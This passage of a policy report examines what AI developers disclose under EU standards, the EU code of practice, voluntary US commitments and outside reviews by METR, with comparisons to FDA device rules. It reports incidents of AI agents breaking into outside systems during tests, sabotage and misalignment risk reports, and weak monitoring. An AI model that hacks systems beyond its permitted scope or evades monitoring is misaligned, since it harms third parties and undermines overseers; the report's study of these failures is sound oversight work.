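The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning a legal duty into a specification takes people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the finished text. It declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards committees, because they would exclude every firm that provides AI systems. Engineers from those firms can also stop a committee from setting impossible requirements, such as a failure limit so low that no firm could afford the tests to prove it had met it. These are strong reasons for including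 firms, but much weaker reasons for hiding whom the experts work for or for letting firms argue about an accuracy limit without showing their results.

Common specifications alone would not solve the information problem, because the Commission would still depend on firms for facts about failures. Firms would become advisers instead of drafters. According to delegation theory, that change is preferable mainly where the important tests have not yet been done.

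The Commission may also have more control over the committee than its critics suggest. Hennessy and Mügge studied more than fifty documents and held ten off-the-record interviews between October 2024 and March 2025. They conclude that the Commission has intervened in the AI work to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights, and warn that too much intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed just over ten people, several of them anonymous, who describe a committee dominated by large companies. Both studies depend on who was willing to talk about a confidential process, so they are better evidence of how the committee works than of how often any one group gets its way.

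In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to cover the delay.

### Who can read the standards

Anyone can read the AI Act for free, but CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards and sell them through national bodies. A small firm that wants to follow EN 18286, or a rejected job applicant who wants to know what an employer's software supplier had to do, normally has to buy a copy. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a download after purchase. But the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is on the Greek standards body's website.

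The Court of Justice weakened this arrangement in March 2024. The Commission had refused a request from two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of harmonised standards. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested.

The Commission takes this to mean that it must disclose a standard only once the Official Journal refers to it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the reference to EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026. By the Commission's reasoning, people should now be able to get the text on request, though they could not read the committee's reasons for any particular clause.

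The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in autumn 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and address access to standards and the use of common specifications.

In November 2025, JTC 21 had 40 projects, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. By October 2026, only EN 18286 had been through the whole process. Providers preparing for the high-risk rules in December 2027 therefore have an official standard on quality management but none on accuracy. Until one appears, each provider must decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and be ready to defend that choice to a national authority.

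## Which disclosures survived the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

The AI Act lets providers of general-purpose AI models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission published that code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. A comparison of the drafts shows which disclosures its independent authors weakened, kept or strengthened.

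### How the code works and who wrote it

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover almost every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act's first test for systemic risk is the computing power used in training. Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models would meet this test, while the drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind.

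In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a firm that follows it can still break the law. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal commentary from early 2025, the Commission takes a firm's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

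The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, and the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the first consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The roughly 1,000 participants could also join four working groups. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, but the draft lists no equivalent for civil society groups.

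Firms had more access than other participants but did not write the text, whereas their employees can draft clauses on the standards committee.

The legal commentary reports that industry opposed any duty beyond the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups pushed for stronger measures, such as mandatory assessment by outsiders.

### What changed from draft to draft

The chairs' notes on the third draft, of March 2025, explain many of the changes since the second. The final version has no such notes, so the reasons for the last round of changes are harder to establish. The table compares the three versions, relying on the chairs' notes for the second draft.

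| Disclosure | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Included | Removed | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | Expected, with an exception for similar models | Expected from November 2025, with wider exceptions | Expected, or the firm justifies going without |
| Publication of safety reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Summaries only, where necessary |
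| Regular updates of safety reports | Every six months, as some read it | Only after a material change | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models |
| Check on whether the firm followed its own safety plan | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Keeping incident records | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |

The performance indicators were meant to show whether a firm had carried out each measure. The chairs said they removed those on monitoring a model after release because they were inflexible and easy to game, and removed others because some commenters had mistaken them for compulsory steps. Complaints therefore played a part, but the chairs did not say who had complained.

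Regulators probably lost little information about failures when the indicators were removed. Those the chairs moved into the copyright measures concerned matters such as whether a firm described its policy in a single document. Regulators may have lost more when the chairs deleted the second draft's requirement that firms define their levels of risk on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs removed it because it conflicted with the freedom to define levels in different ways. Without a common scale, the AI Office cannot easily tell whether two companies mean the same thing by an unacceptable risk.

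Firms' influence is easier to see in the rules on outside evaluation. Some commenters objected that there were too few qualified evaluators, so the chairs delayed the requirement until November 2025. Others did not want to work with evaluators who would not protect trade secrets. The chairs confirmed that providers could refuse such evaluators, even if that left them with none. The trade-secret objection almost certainly came from providers, since only they had trade secrets at stake.

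Outside evaluation survived in the final code, but in a weaker form than civil society groups had wanted. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a firm that used no independent evaluator to explain which of two permitted exceptions applied. A firm that did use one must explain its choice of evaluator and pass on any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

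The chairs narrowed the duty to publish, as industry wanted, but the evidence does not show that industry caused the change. The second draft required firms to publish redacted versions of their safety framework, which is a firm's general plan for managing severe risks, and of the Model Report on each model. The chairs acknowledged that publishing these documents was already common practice in the industry, but they limited the duty to cases where publication is necessary to assess and reduce risk. They said this was to align the code with the AI Act. Industry had made the same general argument, but the chairs did not attribute the change to anyone's comments.

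Incident reporting rules became stricter in most respects. Commenters broadly agreed that incident reporting belonged in the code and asked for clearer deadlines. The final code gives firms two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike the third draft, it also requires a report when a firm reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption or breach. However, it allows 15 days to report a severe injury, whereas the third draft set a ten-day limit for all grave physical harm.

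The code still leaves a gap in the disclosure of near misses. A firm must report patterns of near misses when they seem connected to a serious incident. If nothing serious happens, the firm may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, but it decides for itself whether the near miss undermines the case for the model's safety.

Provider influence is clearest in the paperwork requirements. The chairs wrote that providers in particular had complained about frequent assessments that would take up time without making models safer. In response, the chairs dropped the six-monthly update and the check on whether a firm had followed its own safety plan in March. The final code reversed much of this in July. A firm must now record, at least once a year, any departures from its plan and the reasons for them. It must also provide six-monthly updates for its most capable models, with exceptions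 such as a model that has not changed.

The second draft also asked firms to document how many business customers and end users each model had, but the chairs removed this because the Act did not require it. The third draft contained a promise not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the AI Office, but the final code includes non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy company culture. Prović points out that the EU whistleblower directive, which the code now refers to, probably does not protect staff outside the EU, such as those in the United States.

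### What the documentation form contains

Every signatory must document its models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for doing so, which marks who may see each item.

| Item on the form | Firms that build on the model | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | On request |
| Intended uses, or restricted ones | Yes | On request |
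| Types of training data and their broad sources | Yes | On request |
| How the firm obtained and selected the data | No | On request |
| Size of the model | A range | A more exact figure, on request |
| Computing power used in training | No | On request |
| Energy used in training | No | On request |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Yes | No |
| Test results or failure rates | Not on the form | Not on the form |

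Firms that build on a model should receive the items meant for them without having to ask. The AI Office must request its items, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. A national authority has to go through the Office. For example, an authority investigating a CV-ranking tool built on another company's model would ask the Office to obtain the model's documentation from that company.

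The public has no right to see anything in the form. Oliver and Bommasani only encourage firms to consider publishing some of it, though the Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

The form covers acceptable uses, but it gives the Office little information that it could not find itself. A firm can supply a link to its usage policy, which is normally public. It then describes, in about 200 words, either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, drawing on its existing terms, advertising and technical documents. The form does not require evidence that the model performs well in the intended uses or that the firm enforces its restrictions.

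If a firm building on the model asks for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, the provider must supply it, subject to trade secret protections. A company developing a medical chatbot could use this to ask how often the model gives unsafe advice. *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists a 14-day deadline for such answers among the changes made after the third draft, along with stronger wording on confidentiality. The published drafts do not identify who requested the deadline, which helps the firms that ask, or the confidentiality wording, which protects the providers.

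### Test results for the most capable models

The AI Office learns much more about models with systemic risk. A provider must send it a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider has sent an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, how the testers scored them, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

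The firm must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which the third draft's list of contents did not include. Five samples help show an official what a test involved, but they rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that five samples include an example is about 5%. If it misbehaves in 10% of runs, the chance is 41%. An official who wants to check a low failure rate will need a larger sample, which the Office can request.

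The regulator therefore receives failure rates, but mainly for dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Samwald and colleagues list unreliable performance and discriminatory bias as possible sources of systemic risk, so a firm could include figures on them. But it has no general duty to report how often its model gives wrong medical advice or misjudges a job applicant, and those figures would matter most for deciding which everyday uses to permit.

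The public may get a summary of the Model Report, without commercially sensitive details. Firms do not have to publish the summary if the model is as safe as an earlier one under the code's criteria.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

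Meta refused to sign the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta said the code held back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either, though their absence alone does not show that they refused.

Firms had practical reasons to sign. The European Commission (2025) promised that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

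### What the AI Office has received since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for the first year after they took effect in August 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Models already on sale when the rules took effect have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

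The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. These channels can bring in facts that a developer has left out of its own file.

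Outsiders can tell little about what the Office knows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Gao (2026) quotes the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. OpenAI had signed the code, which requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But these reports are confidential, so a member of parliament would not necessarily know whether the Office had received one.

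*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under these rules by early December. Its questions may have produced valuable evidence, but outsiders cannot yet compare the answers with what the firms had volunteered.

### Partners or joint managers?

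The case for involving the firms starts with the Office's lack of expertise and information. Prović argues that the Office needed technical staff able to examine the systems of wealthy companies, and that firms' documentation could give it its first view of how they manage risk. Companies also had to be willing to sign the code, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promoted it as suited to them. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes her describing the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

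Álvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón see the same closeness as a problem. They compared the code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and argued in August 2026 that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of AI governance. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* summarises their argument that the companies help turn general duties into working procedures while also supplying much of the computing infrastructure and expertise that everyone else relies on, which makes it harder for elected politicians to change course.

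The drafting history supports this argument only in part. Firms' objections softened the third draft, but the final code restored two of the duties that providers had most disliked. The argument is stronger for what came afterwards. The signatories, who are the firms that must disclose, now discuss how to interpret the disclosure duties and apply the code consistently in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Civil society groups are represented in the separate Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act as a whole and elected one co-chair for commercial and one for non-commercial interests in November 2026.

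Firms' bargaining power was also limited because the law applied to them whether or not they signed. Meta must still document its models and, where they pose systemic risk, assess and report on them. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up a predictable way to prove compliance, and the Office lost a standard set of documents to compare with those of Meta's competitors.

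## What have firms disclosed under voluntary commitments?

Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, though neither signed all of the EU's code of practice. No law backs the Accord, and companies that ignore it face no fine. Leading developers made similar promises to governments in 2023 and 2024, so there is now a record of what they disclose when disclosure is voluntary.

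### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Nine more joined over the next year or so. The promises included letting experts attack their models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and sharing information about risks with governments and each other.

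The most useful promise for anyone writing a list of permitted uses was to publish a report on each major new model, describing its capabilities, limitations, safety tests, and suitable and unsuitable uses. But the promise covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could sell a weaker model for screening job applicants without publishing anything about it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and a company that could not keep a model's risks below them would not develop or release it. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society, but they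 would still share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

### The Accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Accord's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

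The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text at length. Each company that trains and releases frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, should do the following:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not break into systems.
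2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The audit reports therefore go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to a government, a customer or the public. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to reach the internet, the board committee should make sure the company fixes this. If that doesn't happen, the company has broken its promise, but outsiders will probably never know.

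| Commitment | Companies | What they promised to report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Capabilities, limitations, safety tests, suitable and unsuitable uses | The public |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | A framework for severe risks and how the company applies it | The public, with more detail for trusted bodies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's board |

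The Accord makes a more general promise of outside checks than companies made in 2023, but its reports reach fewer people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but anyone can check the objection against the Accord's text.

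Auditors have some standards to work from. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a startup called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Congress would then probably start from standards that the companies had written.

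Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it relies on practices that several signatories already had. Deutscher notes that leading developers' controls do not always work, citing the attack on Hugging Face. A company could have had controls, a team to check them and a board committee, and still had the incident.

### How well companies kept the earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight promises from 2023 and applied it to what the 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

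A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. The researchers could score only what was public, and a company with excellent security might say nothing about it for fear of helping thieves. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. Either way, a government that accepted the promises cannot tell from public evidence which of the 11 companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they meet each promise, in a form that others can verify.

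Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. An AI company might fairly object to these criteria, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way engineers estimate the probability that a pump will fail.

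That objection does not explain all the gaps. Nearly all the companies gave no numerical limit for the risk they would tolerate and did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds, but outsiders cannot test a promise such as "we will stop if the risk becomes unacceptable".

### What companies publish most and least

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a regular survey, measures disclosure more broadly. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a fact that a company either discloses or does not. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

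Some of the fall comes from changes in the survey, which added indicators on data collection, use and monitoring in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The averages for the two years are therefore not directly comparable, though the range of scores in 2025 is still striking. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose most of these facts and stay in business, although a rival with a more advanced model may have more secrets to protect.

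Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. They have been more willing to describe what their models can do. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in 2023, developers earned roughly 60% of the available points for disclosing each of three things: basic facts about the model, its capabilities, and its limitations. They earned almost none for disclosing its effects on users.

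A company could earn the points for limitations by saying that its chatbot sometimes invents facts, without revealing how often. That warning is true of every chatbot, so it is nearly useless to a regulator deciding whether to allow this one in pharmacies.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders publish more about its internal evidence than most of its competitors have, so it is the best test of what voluntary disclosure can achieve. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it presented as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. The report rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside it.

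In its next report, published in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report of a model automating a key field.

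Anthropic published its next report, which runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment.

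In its review of this part, published on 20 October, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and only slightly to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

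The difference matters because the models' limited abilities are the least durable of these reasons. An effective safeguard should keep working for a while as models improve, but if a model is safe mostly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, the next one may not be safe. A regulator that read only "low risk, and an independent reviewer agrees" would miss this difference and might attach the same conditions to both models.

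METR had read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore left public readers with too favourable a picture of one of the safeguards that Anthropic's argument relied on.

The public version was too reassuring, and only someone who had read both versions could tell. This does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Details of monitoring can help attackers, which is a sound reason to leave them out of a public document.

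Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so METR checked Anthropic's reasoning but did not test its records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the changes METR made in response to its comments were limited to wording, clarifications and a point of method. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review through, but readers of published reviews cannot know how many critical ones other companies have vetoed.

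Anthropic has since given six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and has given up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October.

Three weeks later METR published a high-access study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings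 depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's better access therefore gave the public a better-informed judgement to trust, but no more evidence to examine. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its August report describes an updated version. When a company sets the limit, measures its own distance from it and decides which measurements to publish, an outsider with access to the records is the main check on all three.

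### Policies, test results and failure rates

These cases suggest that companies disclose written policies more readily than other kinds of information. Twelve companies published a safety framework after the Seoul summit, and any customer can read a usage policy. A policy is easy to publish because it describes what the company intends, and the company can keep it vague.

Capability results come next, partly because strong scores help sell the product. Companies are more guarded about results in dangerous areas and about their internal models, as Anthropic's redactions on research speed show.

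Failure rates are the hardest information to get, and some of the most informative ones have come out because an outsider was involved. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. AISI reported on 4 August that the model had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic published a detailed account of its own, but only after AISI had made the incident public.

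Anthropic did come forward first about a separate set of incidents, disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had broken into outside systems three times during security tests that were supposed to run offline. It had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

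Expecting an outside reader helped Anthropic correct its own count. The episode also shows that a company can look safer by dividing its incidents by a larger number of transcripts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about two in 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. Neither figure is a failure rate for security testing, because many of those transcripts gave the model no chance to reach a real system. Anthropic did not present them as failure rates, but a less careful company could mislead a consultation by quoting either figure accurately.

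Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic, whose lapses are well documented because it published many of them and let METR publish others. Much less is known about failures inside the other signatories. The main exception is METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in its report.

### The case for voluntary promises, and the reply

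Defenders of voluntary commitments first point to their speed. The six companies signed the Accord within eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed that agents had attacked it, while the EU's code of practice and its first harmonised standard for AI took far longer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

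Voluntary disclosure can also reveal facts that no official would think to ask for. Anthropic, for example, disclosed lapses in training and in filtering its traffic, and thezvi credits the company for publishing alarming facts it could have withheld, assuming it did not leave out the worst. A rule that punished every admission might lead companies to look less carefully for lapses.

Voluntary disclosure depends on the company, and the companies whose records a regulator most needs may be the least willing to share them. By the logic of unravelling, officials should then count a company's silence against it, but only if they know it has something to disclose. All six signatories made the same promise, yet Gray Swan found that some of their models cheat far more often than others, a difference that nothing in the Accord would reveal.

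A company can also know about a problem and not disclose it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, such warnings would go to a committee of the board. That might well have led to a better decision, but a regulator would still have learned of the warnings only from the press.

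Some signatories do not treat the Accord as a substitute for law. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". The next step could be compulsory audits, or simply a duty to send the auditor's report to a public authority as well as to the board. This duty would add very little burden for a company that already keeps its promise, since the report would exist anyway. It would also stop the company from deciding, after reading the findings, whether officials should see them.

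## What happens in medicine and driving, where developers already propose the permitted uses?

A company that wants to sell AI software for reading medical scans in the United States usually has to show the government its test results first. It also proposes what the software is for. Driverless-car companies propose where their cars may drive, and in Utah a start-up proposed which medicines its AI could renew. In each case the developer drafts the list of permitted uses and a public authority approves, trims or rejects it. A developer that discloses nothing may get no permission, so it has a stronger reason to share information than it would when filling in a consultation form.

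### How a device maker describes its uses

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The maker writes the device's "indications for use", which state the condition it helps to detect or treat and the patients it is meant for. A maker might propose software that flags suspected strokes on adults' head scans so that a specialist looks at those scans sooner. If the FDA allowed this, the maker could sell the software for that use, but it would need new permission to advertise it for children or as a replacement for the specialist. US law generally lets doctors use a device outside its indications.

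The maker's wording matters here much as intended purpose does in EU law, except that the FDA compares the wording with evidence before sale. Most AI devices reach the market roughly like this:

1. The maker picks a similar device that is already legally on sale.
2. It drafts the indications for use.
3. It tests its software, often on stored scans for which experts have agreed the right answer. It reports the share of sick patients the software catches and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.
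4. FDA reviewers check whether the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. They can ask for more data or narrower wording.
5. If they are satisfied, the FDA clears the device and publishes the indications, usually with a summary that the maker wrote.

Under this procedure, test results limit the list of permitted uses. A maker that has tested its software only on adults will struggle to get permission for its use on children, so it must either pay for more tests or accept a narrower use. Firms that suggested examples for the EU's high-risk guidelines did not face this choice, because the Commission did not ask them for test results.

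### What the public summary leaves out

AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA released summaries of safety and effectiveness for the AI devices on its list but omitted most of what the makers had submitted. A figure missing from a summary may therefore still be in the FDA's files.

Three studies illustrate the gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* covers 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on a study of 903 devices. The largest, by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, covers 1,357 devices up to December 2025. HealthDay (2026) and AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* both summarise it.

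| What the researchers could find | Devices examined | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study at the time of clearance | 903 | 55.9% |
| Detailed results of performance tests | 692 | 46.1% |
| The age of the people in the tests | 692 | 18.4% |
| Their race or ethnicity | 692 | 3.6% |
| A prospective study for the period after release | 692 | 9.0% |
| A registered prospective trial | 1,357 | 2.5% |
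| A test of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 1,357 | 0.2% |

The top two percentages differ partly because the researchers asked different questions about different sets of devices. By either measure, outsiders cannot find proper performance figures for about half of the devices.

A summary that gives one overall figure and no patient ages can hide poor results in older patients. Suppose the stroke software caught 186 of 200 strokes in its tests, or 93%. If it caught 174 of the 180 strokes in patients under 80, it caught only 12 of the 20 in older patients, or 60%. A hospital with many very old patients would want to know this.

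The small number of trials is easier to defend, because makers can test scan-reading software on stored images without following patients forward in time, as a prospective trial does. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 31 of the other 298. But showing that software spots strokes on stored images doesn't show that more patients recover because of it. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that makers or researchers had tested patient outcomes for only three devices.

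The FDA's guiding principles recommend attention to demographics, but it is unknown whether anyone has enforced them, according to Chen, a researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*.

Outsiders know even less about failures after release. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes many of these reports, but the reports do not include how many scans the software analysed. A tool used in 500 hospitals will collect more reports than an equally good tool used in five hospitals. Some failures will never produce a report, because a radiologist who trusts the software may not learn that it missed a tumour.

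### Where a driverless car may drive itself

The equivalent list for a driverless car is its operational design domain, which sets the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the car may drive itself. The company defines this domain because it knows best where its software works. A company might choose the mapped streets of one city, at up to 35 miles per hour, by day and night but not in heavy fog.

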